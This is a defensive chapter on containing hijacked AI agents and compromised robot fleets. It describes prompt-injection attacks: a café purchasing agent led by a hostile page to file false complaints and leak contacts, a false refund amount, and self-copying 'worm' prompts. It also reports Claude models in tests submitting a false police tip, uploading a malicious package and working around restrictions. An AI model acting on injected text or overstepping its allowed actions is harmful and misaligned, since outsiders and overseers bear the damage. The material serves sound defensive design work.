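A car on a motorway can stop safely only in the right place. When researchers disabled the Jeep's transmission in 2015, the loss of drive was itself the hazard. The car should instead reach what standards for automated vehicles call a minimum-risk condition, and Sun and colleagues give the example of pulling over to the roadside. Braking gently from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 m, and something trustworthy has to steer throughout. A car that may lose its main computer therefore needs a separate controller with its own brakes and steering, and enough sensing to follow a lane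 and find the hard shoulder. If the car has lost its steering too, the least bad option is probably to slow down in its lane with the hazard lights on, which leaves the drivers behind it to avoid a collision.

The delivery robot has a smaller version of this problem when its limiter stops it halfway across a road. A circuit that measures only wheel speed cannot detect where the robot is, and letting a hostile computer drive the robot the rest of the way to the kerb would be worse than stopping. The designer can give the limiter its own flashing light to warn drivers, and fit a hand lever that frees the wheels so that a passer-by can push the robot off the road. The lever should be purely mechanical so that an intruder cannot use the computer to release the brakes on a hill.

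## Limiting the harm a hijacked software agent can do to outsiders

The harm a hijacked software agent can do to outsiders depends on what it can read, send, buy, change and publish, so its designer has to limit those abilities. An attacker can often hijack an agent without breaking into its software, by planting instructions in the web pages, emails or bug reports that it reads. The agent may then follow those instructions with its user's permissions.

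### How a stranger's text gains the user's authority

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. People usually picture it instead as a command hidden in a document. In the paper's example, an agent is settling a dispute over a damaged item. The buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy to claim $1,074.99, while the platform's order record allows $899.99. The agent was already going to issue a refund, so the buyer doesn't need to give it a new task. If the seller pays for refunds, the seller loses an extra $175.

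In an invented example, a café owner asks a purchasing agent to find a cheaper supplier of paper cups and order some for under £200. The agent can browse the web, pay by card, read the café's contacts and send email from its account.

1. The agent searches for cups and opens a page that a dishonest seller controls.
2. Beside the prices, the page carries a false notice. It accuses the café's current supplier of selling unsafe cups, and tells buyers to report this and pass on the details of other affected businesses before ordering.
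3. The model receives the owner's request and the page together. Nothing reliably tells it which words come from someone entitled to give orders, and the notice looks like a condition of the purchase.
4. The agent emails a complaint to a consumer-protection office and two trade associations. It also sends the seller the names and phone numbers of a dozen other café owners from the contacts list.
5. It orders the cups, which arrive on time and at a good price.

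The mail server accepts the messages because the agent has logged in with the café's credentials, and the recipients see a real business's address. Checks on the login, the card and the sender's identity would all pass. The supplier has to answer a false accusation, officials spend time on it, and a stranger has the café owners' phone numbers. The owner who deployed the agent has saved money and has no reason to look in the sent folder.

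### Which outsiders are exposed

A hijacked agent can leak the data of people who have never heard of it, because someone else gave it access to their details. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database led the agents to email the summary to an outside address as well. The applicants were fictional, but real ones could not have seen or prevented the leak.

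A hijacked agent's messages can waste recipients' time or mislead them. They can also harm the people they are about, who may end up worse off than the recipients. For example, if an agent sends a false complaint about a cup supplier, the supplier might not learn of it until an inspector arrives.

A hijacked agent that can reach other computer systems over the internet puts their owners at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into outsiders' real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one case from January 2026, which the company did not find until August.

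An agent that can publish software can harm anyone who installs it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one of the same four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code.

An operator can identify the exposed outsiders by listing everyone the agent can reach through each of its permissions.

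### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline makes an AI coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, it set up an agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer where it worked. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on that computer.

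The agent was permitted to read Cline's code and respond to reports, but not to change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated job that published new versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

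The people affected were the tool's users, who had never dealt with the bug-sorting agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer it runs on. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one developer or automated system can download a package repeatedly.

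Cline found no malicious code in the release and no access to users' data, and it rated the effect on users as low. That rating fits what happened, but the attacker chose to install a legitimate program and could have used the same credential to publish one that stole passwords. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, expressed relief that the attacker went no further.

The evidence is weaker on how the attacker got the credential. Cline lists prompt injection among the techniques involved, but its account describes what an attacker could have done and doesn't include the text that hijacked the agent. Khan, whose statement the AI Incident Database records, tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project. The route is well explained and very plausible, but nobody has published a record of the theft itself.

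The bad release was found and withdrawn quickly, in eight hours. But by then the agent had been open to strangers for 50 days, and the credential had stayed valid for eight more days after that.

### A false police tip with no attacker

An agent can harm outsiders in much the same way without being hijacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on an outside server and accessing data that its owners had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

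The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip through its form. In the tip, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. The site gave no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

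ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and that police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police had not known about the tip. They then searched their records and found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

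A spam filter at the receiving end caught the tip, so no detective wasted time on it, and the police found no sign of a breach. But no other safeguard worked in time, and the police did not explain why the filter caught this message. A more detailed tip, or one that named someone, might have got through. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Other outsiders lost money or control of their systems, at least briefly. Bot Mutiny describes a model querying a state agency's database without paying its fee, and another running commands on a university's server. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can do little to check this, because most of them learned of the incidents from Anthropic. That is a good reason to take seriously the call for independent verification from Conrad Stosz of the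 oversight organisation Transluce.

The test instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions allows anything its writer forgot, whereas a list of permitted actions would have excluded the police form without anyone having to think of it.

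Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. A filter for hostile text would not have helped in these cases, because there was none. Limits on what an agent can do protect outsiders whether or not the agent has been hijacked, although each limit also stops some legitimate work.

### Least privilege

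Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that buys cups needs to read prices and make payments. It doesn't need access to the contacts list or email, because it can place orders through a shop's checkout. The agent's credentials and tools have to enforce these limits, because text on a hostile page could override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

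The Cline case shows why an operator should also check permissions beyond those of the agent's own account. The bug-sorting agent's permission to read code and answer reports was fairly harmless by itself, but the agent shared a storage area with a far more powerful job. Cline has since stopped using that storage in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has also removed the agent, so people have to sort the bug reports again. Cline says that future automation will be read-only, with no ability to run commands.

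Most users find it difficult to work out in advance which permissions a task will need. Progent, which limits an agent's tools and the values it can pass to them, has a language model write the rules. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 95.3% to 74.9%, while attacks succeeded almost as often as before (15.4% of the time, down from 17.0%). In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents that work by typing commands, Progent cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models it was tested with, with no measurable gain in security.

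These figures probably understate how much least privilege can protect outsiders. Every attack in the Amazon team's test corrupts a decision that is part of the user's own task, such as the size of a refund, so removing unnecessary tools could not have stopped it. But leaking the café's contacts requires a permission that an agent doesn't need to buy cups, and without that permission it cannot leak them, however convincing the page is. If the task involves sending email, least privilege alone won't prevent a false message.

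### Separating untrusted text from the authority to act

CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, keeps text from strangers away from the model that decides what to do. For the café's order, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the owner's request but no web pages. It writes a short program that searches for cups, collects the prices, picks the cheapest and orders them if they cost less than £200.
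2. A second model reads the web pages and extracts the prices. It has no tools, so it cannot send or buy anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every action. One rule might be that the delivery address must come from the owner's records.

The false notice about unsafe cups reaches only the second model. The program contains no step for sending complaints, and the page cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the guarantee this way: outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but cannot create a new one. A hostile page can still supply a false price. If the program includes an email to the chosen supplier, the page may also influence the address or the wording, which is why the rules in the third step matter.

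*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in early tests CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test, while agents completed about as many tasks as without it. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on systems of several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with a version that also tracks data passing from agent to agent. Agents completed fewer tasks with these defenses, but the drop tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

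Zhang and colleagues got a very different result in November 2026. They built 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes, and ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models, none of them among the newest. The averages were:

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
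| Spotlighting | Marks which text came from outside | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | Enforces rules on tools and their inputs | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
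| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or unsuspicious evidence supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from outside text and restricts the source of key values | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

CaMeL had by far the lowest rate of successful attacks, but it completed only about one task in seven. The low completion rate partly explains the low attack rate, because an agent that fails to issue refunds also can't be tricked into issuing a wrong one. Dividing successful attacks by tasks completed under attack gives about 0.20 with no defence and 0.09 with CaMeL. The adjustment is crude because CaMeL may have completed the easier tasks, but it suggests a roughly twofold improvement rather than the thirteenfold improvement in the raw attack rates.

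Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about data and tested only the separation of planning from reading. Zhang and colleagues required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields, and many of their tasks depend on values the agent has to look up as it goes. The studies also used different attacks. A fixed program prevents attacks that give the agent a new task, as most of AgentDojo's are meant to do, but it is not enough to stop the newer ones, which alter a detail of the existing task.

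*INFUSE* reports that a CaMeL-style control hardly changed the success of attacks on agents that type commands. The researchers had to adapt the design to free-form commands, and they limit their conclusion to that adaptation. Still, an operator should not assume that a result from one kind of agent will hold for another.

DRIFT's isolation step gave the best compromise in the table, but it removes text based on how suspicious the text looks. It cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what goal to pursue, but attacks that made false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. In the café example, it would be more likely to catch "report your supplier" than a plain statement that the supplier's cups are under a safety recall.

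A user can help by stating which source the agent should use for each decision. In about 99% of the cases where two of the models openly resisted an attack, they cited the source the user had named. Every request in the test named such a source, so the result doesn't show how much worse the models would have done without one. Still, a user can tell an agent in one sentence to use email addresses only from the supplier list. Zhang and colleagues suggest building the same idea into the software, so that it accepts each important value only from a source authorized to set it. A refund amount, for example, could come from the order record but not from the buyer.

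Separation therefore suits work that someone can plan in advance, such as buying a known product from approved shops. It works much less well for an assistant that has to "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the next step depends on what strangers have written.

### Caps and delays

Even a low success rate lets some attacks through if there are enough of them. At CaMeL's rate of 1.3%, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks would succeed. Designers should therefore also limit the harm a single successful attack can do. A spending cap is the most familiar limit, but it mainly protects the owner. Outsiders need caps on messages, new recipients, software releases, and the number of people whose records the agent can read. The mail server or payment provider should enforce these caps, since a hijacked agent might ignore its own, much as an intruder could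 ignore the delivery robot's software speed limit.

The number of strangers a hijacked agent can reach depends on the cap and on how long the problem goes unnoticed:

$$N = rT$$

An agent limited to $r = 5$ new recipients a day could reach 360 people if it went undetected for $T = 72$ days, as the false tip did. A daily cap is therefore not enough. The owner could also cap the total at, say, 20 new recipients, after which the agent must stop until someone has read what it sent. This would be a problem if the café had to warn 300 customers about a contaminated cake, so the owner, but not the agent, must be able to lift the cap. Caps also can't stop a single damaging message, such as the police tip, which was one form.

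Delays help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or publishing software. An outbox that holds messages to new recipients for an hour gives the owner time to cancel them. A user whose computer waited a day before accepting new versions would have avoided the Cline release that installed OpenClaw, because Cline withdrew it after eight hours. The same wait would delay urgent security fixes, so a publisher needs a faster route for them, with a stricter check.

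A delay helps only if a person or system reviews the action before the delay ends. Holding the Philadelphia tip for a day would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic didn't look for more than two months. When an agent works overnight or in large automated tests, any action still unreviewed at the end of the delay should expire instead of going ahead.

### Confirmation by the person affected

The outsider who stands to lose from an action often has the best reason to check it. Before sharing a café owner's phone number, the agent's software could message the owner for permission and withhold the number until they agree. A marketplace could show the seller a proposed refund of $1,074.99 with the order record and allow a day for objections. The seller would probably notice sooner than the platform that the refund was $175 too high.

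Asking outsiders to confirm an agent's actions creates unpaid work for people who never asked for the agent, and a hijacked agent could flood them with requests. Any cap on the agent's messages should therefore include confirmation requests. The affected person may also have a reason to refuse a legitimate action, as a dishonest seller would with a fair refund. Their objection should pause the action and bring in a human reviewer, who can still approve it.

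Confirmation is sometimes impossible or harmful. A police force cannot ask a suspect to confirm a tip, and many honest witnesses need to remain anonymous. The safer rule is for agents to submit tip forms only when a person has written the content and asked for it to be sent. Thousands of software users cannot approve each release either, but proof of where the release came from is a practical substitute. Cline now publishes each release with a signed record linking it to a specific version of the source code, which lets a user's computer reject a package without such a record. The record proves only the release's origin, so it would not help if the source code itself were malicious.

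### Whether the user's approval is enough

There is a good case for asking the user to approve sensitive actions, as many products do. The user knows what they asked for, is usually responsible for the account, and can stop a bad action with one click. If the café owner had seen a message to a consumer-protection office, the attack might well have ended there.

But approval requires a user who is present, and nobody was watching each step of the bug-sorting agent's work or of the test that produced the police tip. Even an attentive user may see nothing odd. In the refund case, the user would be asked to approve a refund in a dispute about a refund. Only the amount is wrong, and the user would have to open the order record to see that. If the agent writes the user's summary, the false policy may appear there as the reason for the payment.

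The user may also have too little at stake. Let $c$ be the cost of checking a request properly, $p$ the chance that it is harmful, and $L_u$ and $L_o$ the losses to the user and to outsiders. A user who thinks only of their own losses will check when

$$c < pL_u$$

whereas checking is worthwhile for everyone together when

$$c < p(L_u + L_o)$$

Suppose checking a request takes the user two minutes, worth £1, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful action would cost the user £50 and an outsider £5,000. Each check saves the user an average of 5p, which is less than the £1 their time is worth, but it saves the user and the outsider £5.05 between them. A considerate user might check anyway, but a busy one probably won't, and the outsider can't choose which kind of user the agent has.

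Frequent requests make this worse. At 50 requests a day, the same user would see one harmful request every 20 days on average, after about a thousand harmless ones, and probably wouldn't read it as carefully as the first request. Adding approval requests can therefore reduce protection, even though each one looks like an extra safeguard.

Approval is more useful when the other limits have already made requests for it rare. The café's agent could buy from approved shops freely and need approval only before contacting someone new, sharing another person's details or making a public statement. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should fill in the approval screen with the exact recipient, the full text and the source of each important value. For actions that could harm many outsiders at once, such as a software release, approval should come from a second person who did not set the task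 and will be accountable for the result.

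## Stopping a compromise from spreading to other agents

A compromised agent can harm other agents in three ways. It can infect them by altering their software or instructions. It can command them through a credential or online service that they share. Or it can send them false information, which they act on even though their software is intact.

The right response depends on how the compromise is spreading. An infection spreads through contact, so removing infected robots quickly can end an outbreak. An intruder with a shared credential might command all 500 delivery robots within seconds, long before anyone could collect them. Reinstalling clean software won't help a robot that is acting on a false report.

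### Infection between robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on four Unitree robot models that starts with the Bluetooth link owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but the keys were built into the firmware and Makris had already posted them online, according to IEEE RAS. Anyone nearby who had the keys could pose as an authorised user and gain full control. The researchers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot would have the same keys and a Bluetooth radio, which is all it would need to attack another robot. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart.

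Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relayed a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch. A patch may exist, but owners have no confirmed version to check for. Makris also warned that an intruder could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware, so a patch might not fix robots that are already compromised.

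Later in 2025, the security company DARKNAVY reportedly showed one robot infecting another at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes researchers taking over an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by voice, then using it to infect an offline robot over a short-range radio link in under three minutes. If this account is right, keeping a robot off the internet does not protect it from a compromised robot nearby.

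There is much better evidence that DARKNAVY hijacked a robot than that the compromise spread to others. Yicai Global's reporter watched the team hijack one humanoid, but the article doesn't mention a second. Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk by the same team, lists takeovers by radio, by a spoken sentence and through the cloud, but no infection between robots. The accounts of the spread, including the one on Slashdot, are retellings.

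The talk revealed a flaw that current owners may never be able to fix. The team took control of a Unitree G1 humanoid through the radio link to its handheld controller, and heise's *39C3* reports that Unitree said only the next generation of hardware can fix the problem. The researchers estimated that Unitree had already sold more than 50,000 G1s.

The best-documented case of spread is UniBLEed, the Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU described earlier, which Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026. A nearby device could request the robot's secret key, which the robot sent in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the service did so for any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot. A compromised G1 could therefore attack a nearby G1 in the same way.

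Laflamme showed that the attack can spread from one G1 to another by testing it on two robots in one room. The test gives little evidence of how often the attack would spread between robots passing in a street, or how far a chain of infections would continue.

*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Unitree's July 2026 fix to its cloud service blocks the exact sequence Laflamme demonstrated, but that someone who already has a robot's key, or whose account is linked to the robot, could still use the route. The remaining flaws are in the robot's firmware, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. Modern Robotics & A.I. identifies the unverified September fix as version 1.5.5.0.

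UniBLEed was easier to contain than UniPwn because it depended on a central service. Unitree stopped the demonstrated attack on every G1 EDU at once by correcting that service. UniPwn needs only an infected robot and a target, so someone has to update each robot.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Software agents can infect one another without any flaw in their code. A self-spreading prompt is a prompt injection that also makes the model copy the prompt into the messages it sends. Suppose a café owner's assistant reads an email containing one. The assistant leaks some contacts and includes the prompt in its next email to a supplier. If the supplier also uses an assistant, that assistant reads the prompt and does the same.

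In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) tested this on email assistants that store old messages and search them when writing new ones. The prompt could stay in an assistant's stored messages until a later email caused the assistant to retrieve it. It then made the assistant reveal confidential information about its user and spread the attack to other assistants.

A self-spreading prompt has to reappear in some form in the assistant's outgoing messages, so a filter can look for it there. The team's own filter caught every such prompt in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. For an assistant that handles 200 harmless messages a day, that would mean about three false alarms, which an owner could probably tolerate. The perfect detection rate may not last, because an attacker who knows about the filter can look for wording that gets past it.

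CaMeL would block many of these prompts without having to recognise them. A prompt could still get through if the assistant's program already includes sending a reply and lets text the assistant has read influence the wording.

### How quickly to remove an infected robot

Whether an infection dies out depends on how many others each infected robot infects before someone removes it:

$$R = cpD$$

Here $c$ is the number of other robots it meets each day, $p$ is the chance of infecting each one, and $D$ is the number of days before removal. Suppose an infected delivery robot meets six others a day and has a 0.25 chance of infecting each. If the operator takes two days to remove it,

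$$R = 6 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 3$$

The first robot infects three others on average, those infect nine, and the outbreak grows. If the operator removes each infected robot after half a day,

$$R = 6 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

When $R$ is below 1, each group of new infections is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. In this example, $R = 1$ when compromised agents are removed after $1/(6 \times 0.25) = 0.67$ days, or 16 hours.

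The difference for a fleet of 500 is large. When $R$ is below 1, the average outbreak reaches $1/(1-R)$ robots, which is four here, including the first. When $R$ is above 1, an outbreak that gets going eventually reaches a share $z$ of the fleet, where

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

For $R = 3$, this gives 94%, or about 470 robots.

These results assume that robots meet at random, that every meeting carries the same risk, and that a robot can infect others as soon as it is infected. They also assume that removal ends the infection for good, so a cleaned robot must not return to the street with the same flaw. The values of $c$ and $p$ are invented, and Laflamme's test with two robots is far too small to estimate $p$. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real spread also depends on how owners configure, patch and run their robots.

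The assumption that robots meet at random is the least realistic one for a delivery fleet, because the robots probably charge together overnight. If 50 of them share a depot, all within Bluetooth range, one infected robot would infect about 12 of the other 49 in a single night at the same 0.25 chance. Removing robots after half a day would no longer stop the outbreak. The operator would do better to switch off Bluetooth in the depot, or at least to check each robot before it goes in.

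The same formula applies to self-spreading prompts. Suppose an infected assistant emails 40 people a day, a fifth of them use a vulnerable assistant, and the prompt infects a tenth of those assistants. The infected assistant then causes $40 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ new infections a day, so its owner has 30 hours to stop it before $R$ reaches 1. If the mail server limits it to five recipients a day, the owner has ten days. A cap on messages therefore protects other agents as well as the people it would have emailed.

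### One credential for many machines

Removing infected machines does not stop an intruder who can command the others through a shared service. A clear recent example is the Shark vacuum flaw mentioned earlier, which a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed in July 2026. Each vacuum used a digital certificate to prove its identity to Amazon's cloud, which relayed commands to it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that a certificate taken from one vacuum could be used to command any other Shark device served by the same regional cluster of Amazon's data centres.

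In one region, tokay0 saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million vacuums, of which roughly 674,000 gave a reply linked to the command feature. This suggests that an attacker might have reached about 674,000 vacuums, but tokay0 tested control only on two he had bought, so his results don't show how many the attack would have worked on.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 reported the problem to SharkNinja on 1 March. He recorded the fix on 20 July, 20 weeks later. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars, in *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. Because the flaw was on the company's side, owners' only defense during those 20 weeks was to disconnect their vacuums.

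The Hookii lawnmowers had a cruder version of the same weakness, with one shared credential that could give access to 267 connected machines. In October 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, the engineer who had accidentally found thousands of exposed vacuum cleaners, found another exposed fleet. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could access 13 million conversations across what appeared to be every active robot Energize Lab had made.

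Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET told The Edge Singapore that he worries more about stolen credentials, management platforms and update systems than about attacks on individual robots, because attackers tend to choose the most efficient route. The published cases support this. UniBLEed requires an attacker or an infected robot to be within Bluetooth range of each victim, while someone with a Shark certificate could have sent commands from anywhere with an internet connection.

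### Why agreement takes more than three robots

Robots that share information need a way to act safely when some of it is false. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) sets out the classic version of this problem. It assumes that a faulty participant may send anything, including different messages to different recipients, as a compromised robot could.

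Suppose three delivery robots, A, B and C, are about to cross a road. Only A can see the traffic, so it tells B and C whether to go or wait. B and C then tell each other what A said. If A is intact, any other intact robot must follow its instruction. If A is compromised, B and C must still make the same choice, so that one doesn't drive off while the other blocks its way.

C receives "wait" from A, but B reports that A said "go". There are two possible explanations:

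- B is compromised. A told both robots to wait, so C must wait.
- A is compromised. It told B to go and C to wait, so C must do whatever B does.

C receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. It must wait in the first case, so it also waits in the second. But in the second case B receives the reverse, "go" from A and "wait" from C, so by the same reasoning it must go. B drives off while C waits, and the two intact robots fail to agree.

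Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D all tell one another what A said and follow the majority. If D is compromised, B and C each have A's instruction and the other's matching report, which together outvote D. If A is compromised, the other three pass on its messages accurately, so they all have the same reports and reach the same decision.

The three-robot argument also works for groups. Any fleet with no more than three times as many robots as there are compromised ones can be divided into three groups, any of which might consist entirely of compromised robots. These groups can then take the parts of A, B and C. To tolerate $f$ compromised robots, a fleet of $n$ therefore needs

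$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

A fleet of 500 could tolerate 166.

This limit applies when messages are unsigned. If every robot signs its messages with its own key, B can forward A's signed "go" and C can forward A's signed "wait". Each then has proof that A sent both, and B cannot invent a message from A. As long as messages arrive within a known time, the robots can agree no matter how many are compromised. But if the whole fleet shares one signing key, B can forge A's signature, and the three-to-one limit applies again.

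Robots can also agree on something false. If A's sensors have missed a lorry, four uncompromised robots will agree to drive in front of it.

### Averages that leave out the extremes

Robots often need to combine measurements, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do. Suppose five delivery robots are waiting to cross a road 20 m wide, which takes them about 13 seconds at 1.5 m/s. They share estimates of how many seconds remain before an approaching car reaches the crossing. Four intact robots report 10, 10, 11 and 12, and a compromised one reports 100. The ordinary average is

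$$\frac{10+10+11+12+100}{5} = 28.6$$

A robot using this figure would start to cross, and the driver would have to brake or swerve. A trimmed average drops the highest and lowest reports first:

$$\frac{10+11+12}{3} = 11$$

With 11 seconds left, the robot stays on the pavement.

A robot designed to tolerate up to $f$ false reports drops the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest. If a false report survives, at most $f-1$ of the dropped reports can be false, so at least one of the $f$ dropped above it and one of the $f$ dropped below it are honest. The result therefore lies between the lowest and highest honest reports, whatever numbers the attacker chooses.

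This guarantee no longer holds once there are more than $f$ false reports. In the table, the robots still drop only one report from each end as the intruder takes over more of the five.

| Compromised robots | Reports | Ordinary average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 11, 12, 100 | 28.6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 | 46.6 | 41 |
| 3 | 10, 11, 100, 100, 100 | 64.2 | 70.3 |
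| 4 | 10, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 82 | 100 |

With three compromised robots, the trimmed average is further from the truth than the ordinary one. With four, trimming removes the only honest report.

The designer who chose $f = 1$ probably assumed that the robots would fail independently. If each robot had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more of the five were compromised would be about 0.1%. But robots in a fleet run the same software, so a 1% chance that someone exploits a shared flaw is a 1% chance of losing all five together. The protection would then fail about ten times as often as the designer expected, and no choice of $f$ would help, because no uncompromised robots would be left to send honest reports.

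### Rules for a fleet

Under the first design rule, each unit must have its own credential, and the service must refuse any command sent with that credential to a different unit. The Shark vacuums already had certificates, so the first part is not enough alone. UniBLEed exposed a similar gap, since a robot's own key offers little protection if the cloud service will decrypt it for a stranger. With both parts in place, a thief who extracts the key from a stolen delivery robot can impersonate only that robot.

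Separate credentials do not protect against a break-in at the operator's console, because the console needs authority over the whole fleet. The command service can limit the damage by accepting instructions for at most, say, 20 robots at a time and requiring a second person to approve anything larger. A fleet-wide stop should be exempt, because someone could be killed while the operator waits for approval. False stops are also dangerous, but mostly when a robot is crossing a road.

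Updates need signatures because they can change every robot in the fleet. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. Encryption alone is not a substitute. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an attacker could recover the keys Unitree used to encrypt its updates, then alter an update that the robot would still trust. When the record appeared in February 2026, no one had published a way to deliver an altered update to a robot.

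Robots should also reject old updates, since an attacker might otherwise reinstall a correctly signed version with a known flaw. Because an attacker could also steal the signing key, the operator should install each update on five robots first, then 50, and only then on the rest. This slows urgent repairs, but a day's delay is usually worth accepting to avoid losing all 500 robots at once.

No unit should trust another merely because both belong to the same fleet. The delivery robots should therefore not accept commands, settings or software from one another. Bluetooth set-up should work only for a few minutes after someone presses a button inside the casing. An infected robot can't press that button, so almost none of the encounters in the spread calculation could pass on the infection. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth altogether and keep their robots on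 isolated Wi-Fi networks, which is sensible for machines already in use.

Robots may still need to share warnings. They can do so safely if a report from another robot can make the receiver more cautious, but never less. A delivery robot can wait because another one reports a car, but it should cross only if its own sensors, or a person who can see the road, confirm that the way is clear. This rule should apply even to reports from robots with good reputation scores, because a robot may have earned its score before it was compromised. One compromised robot could still delay many others with false warnings, so a robot that has waited about a minute should ask the remote operator to check the road.

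Varied software addresses the flaw that all the robots share. If the fleet ran $k$ equally common versions with no flaws in common, an infection could pass only between robots with the same version, and $R$ would fall to $R/k$. Three versions would lower the earlier figure of 3 to exactly 1, which is not quite enough, and four would lower it to 0.75.

In practice, four versions would be expensive, and each would have its own flaws to repair. They might also share code despite their different names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) traces all of Unitree's firmware to one codebase, and UniPwn affected both humanoids and four-legged robots. Even programs written separately tend to share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

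An operator should therefore reserve varied software for the parts where a shared failure would be worst. On the delivery robot, that part is the independent limiter, which should use a different chip and different code from the main computer, with the code ideally written by a different supplier. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the main software might then control 500 planners, but the limiters would still hold every robot to 1.5 m/s.

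## Detecting a compromise, stopping the system and returning it to service

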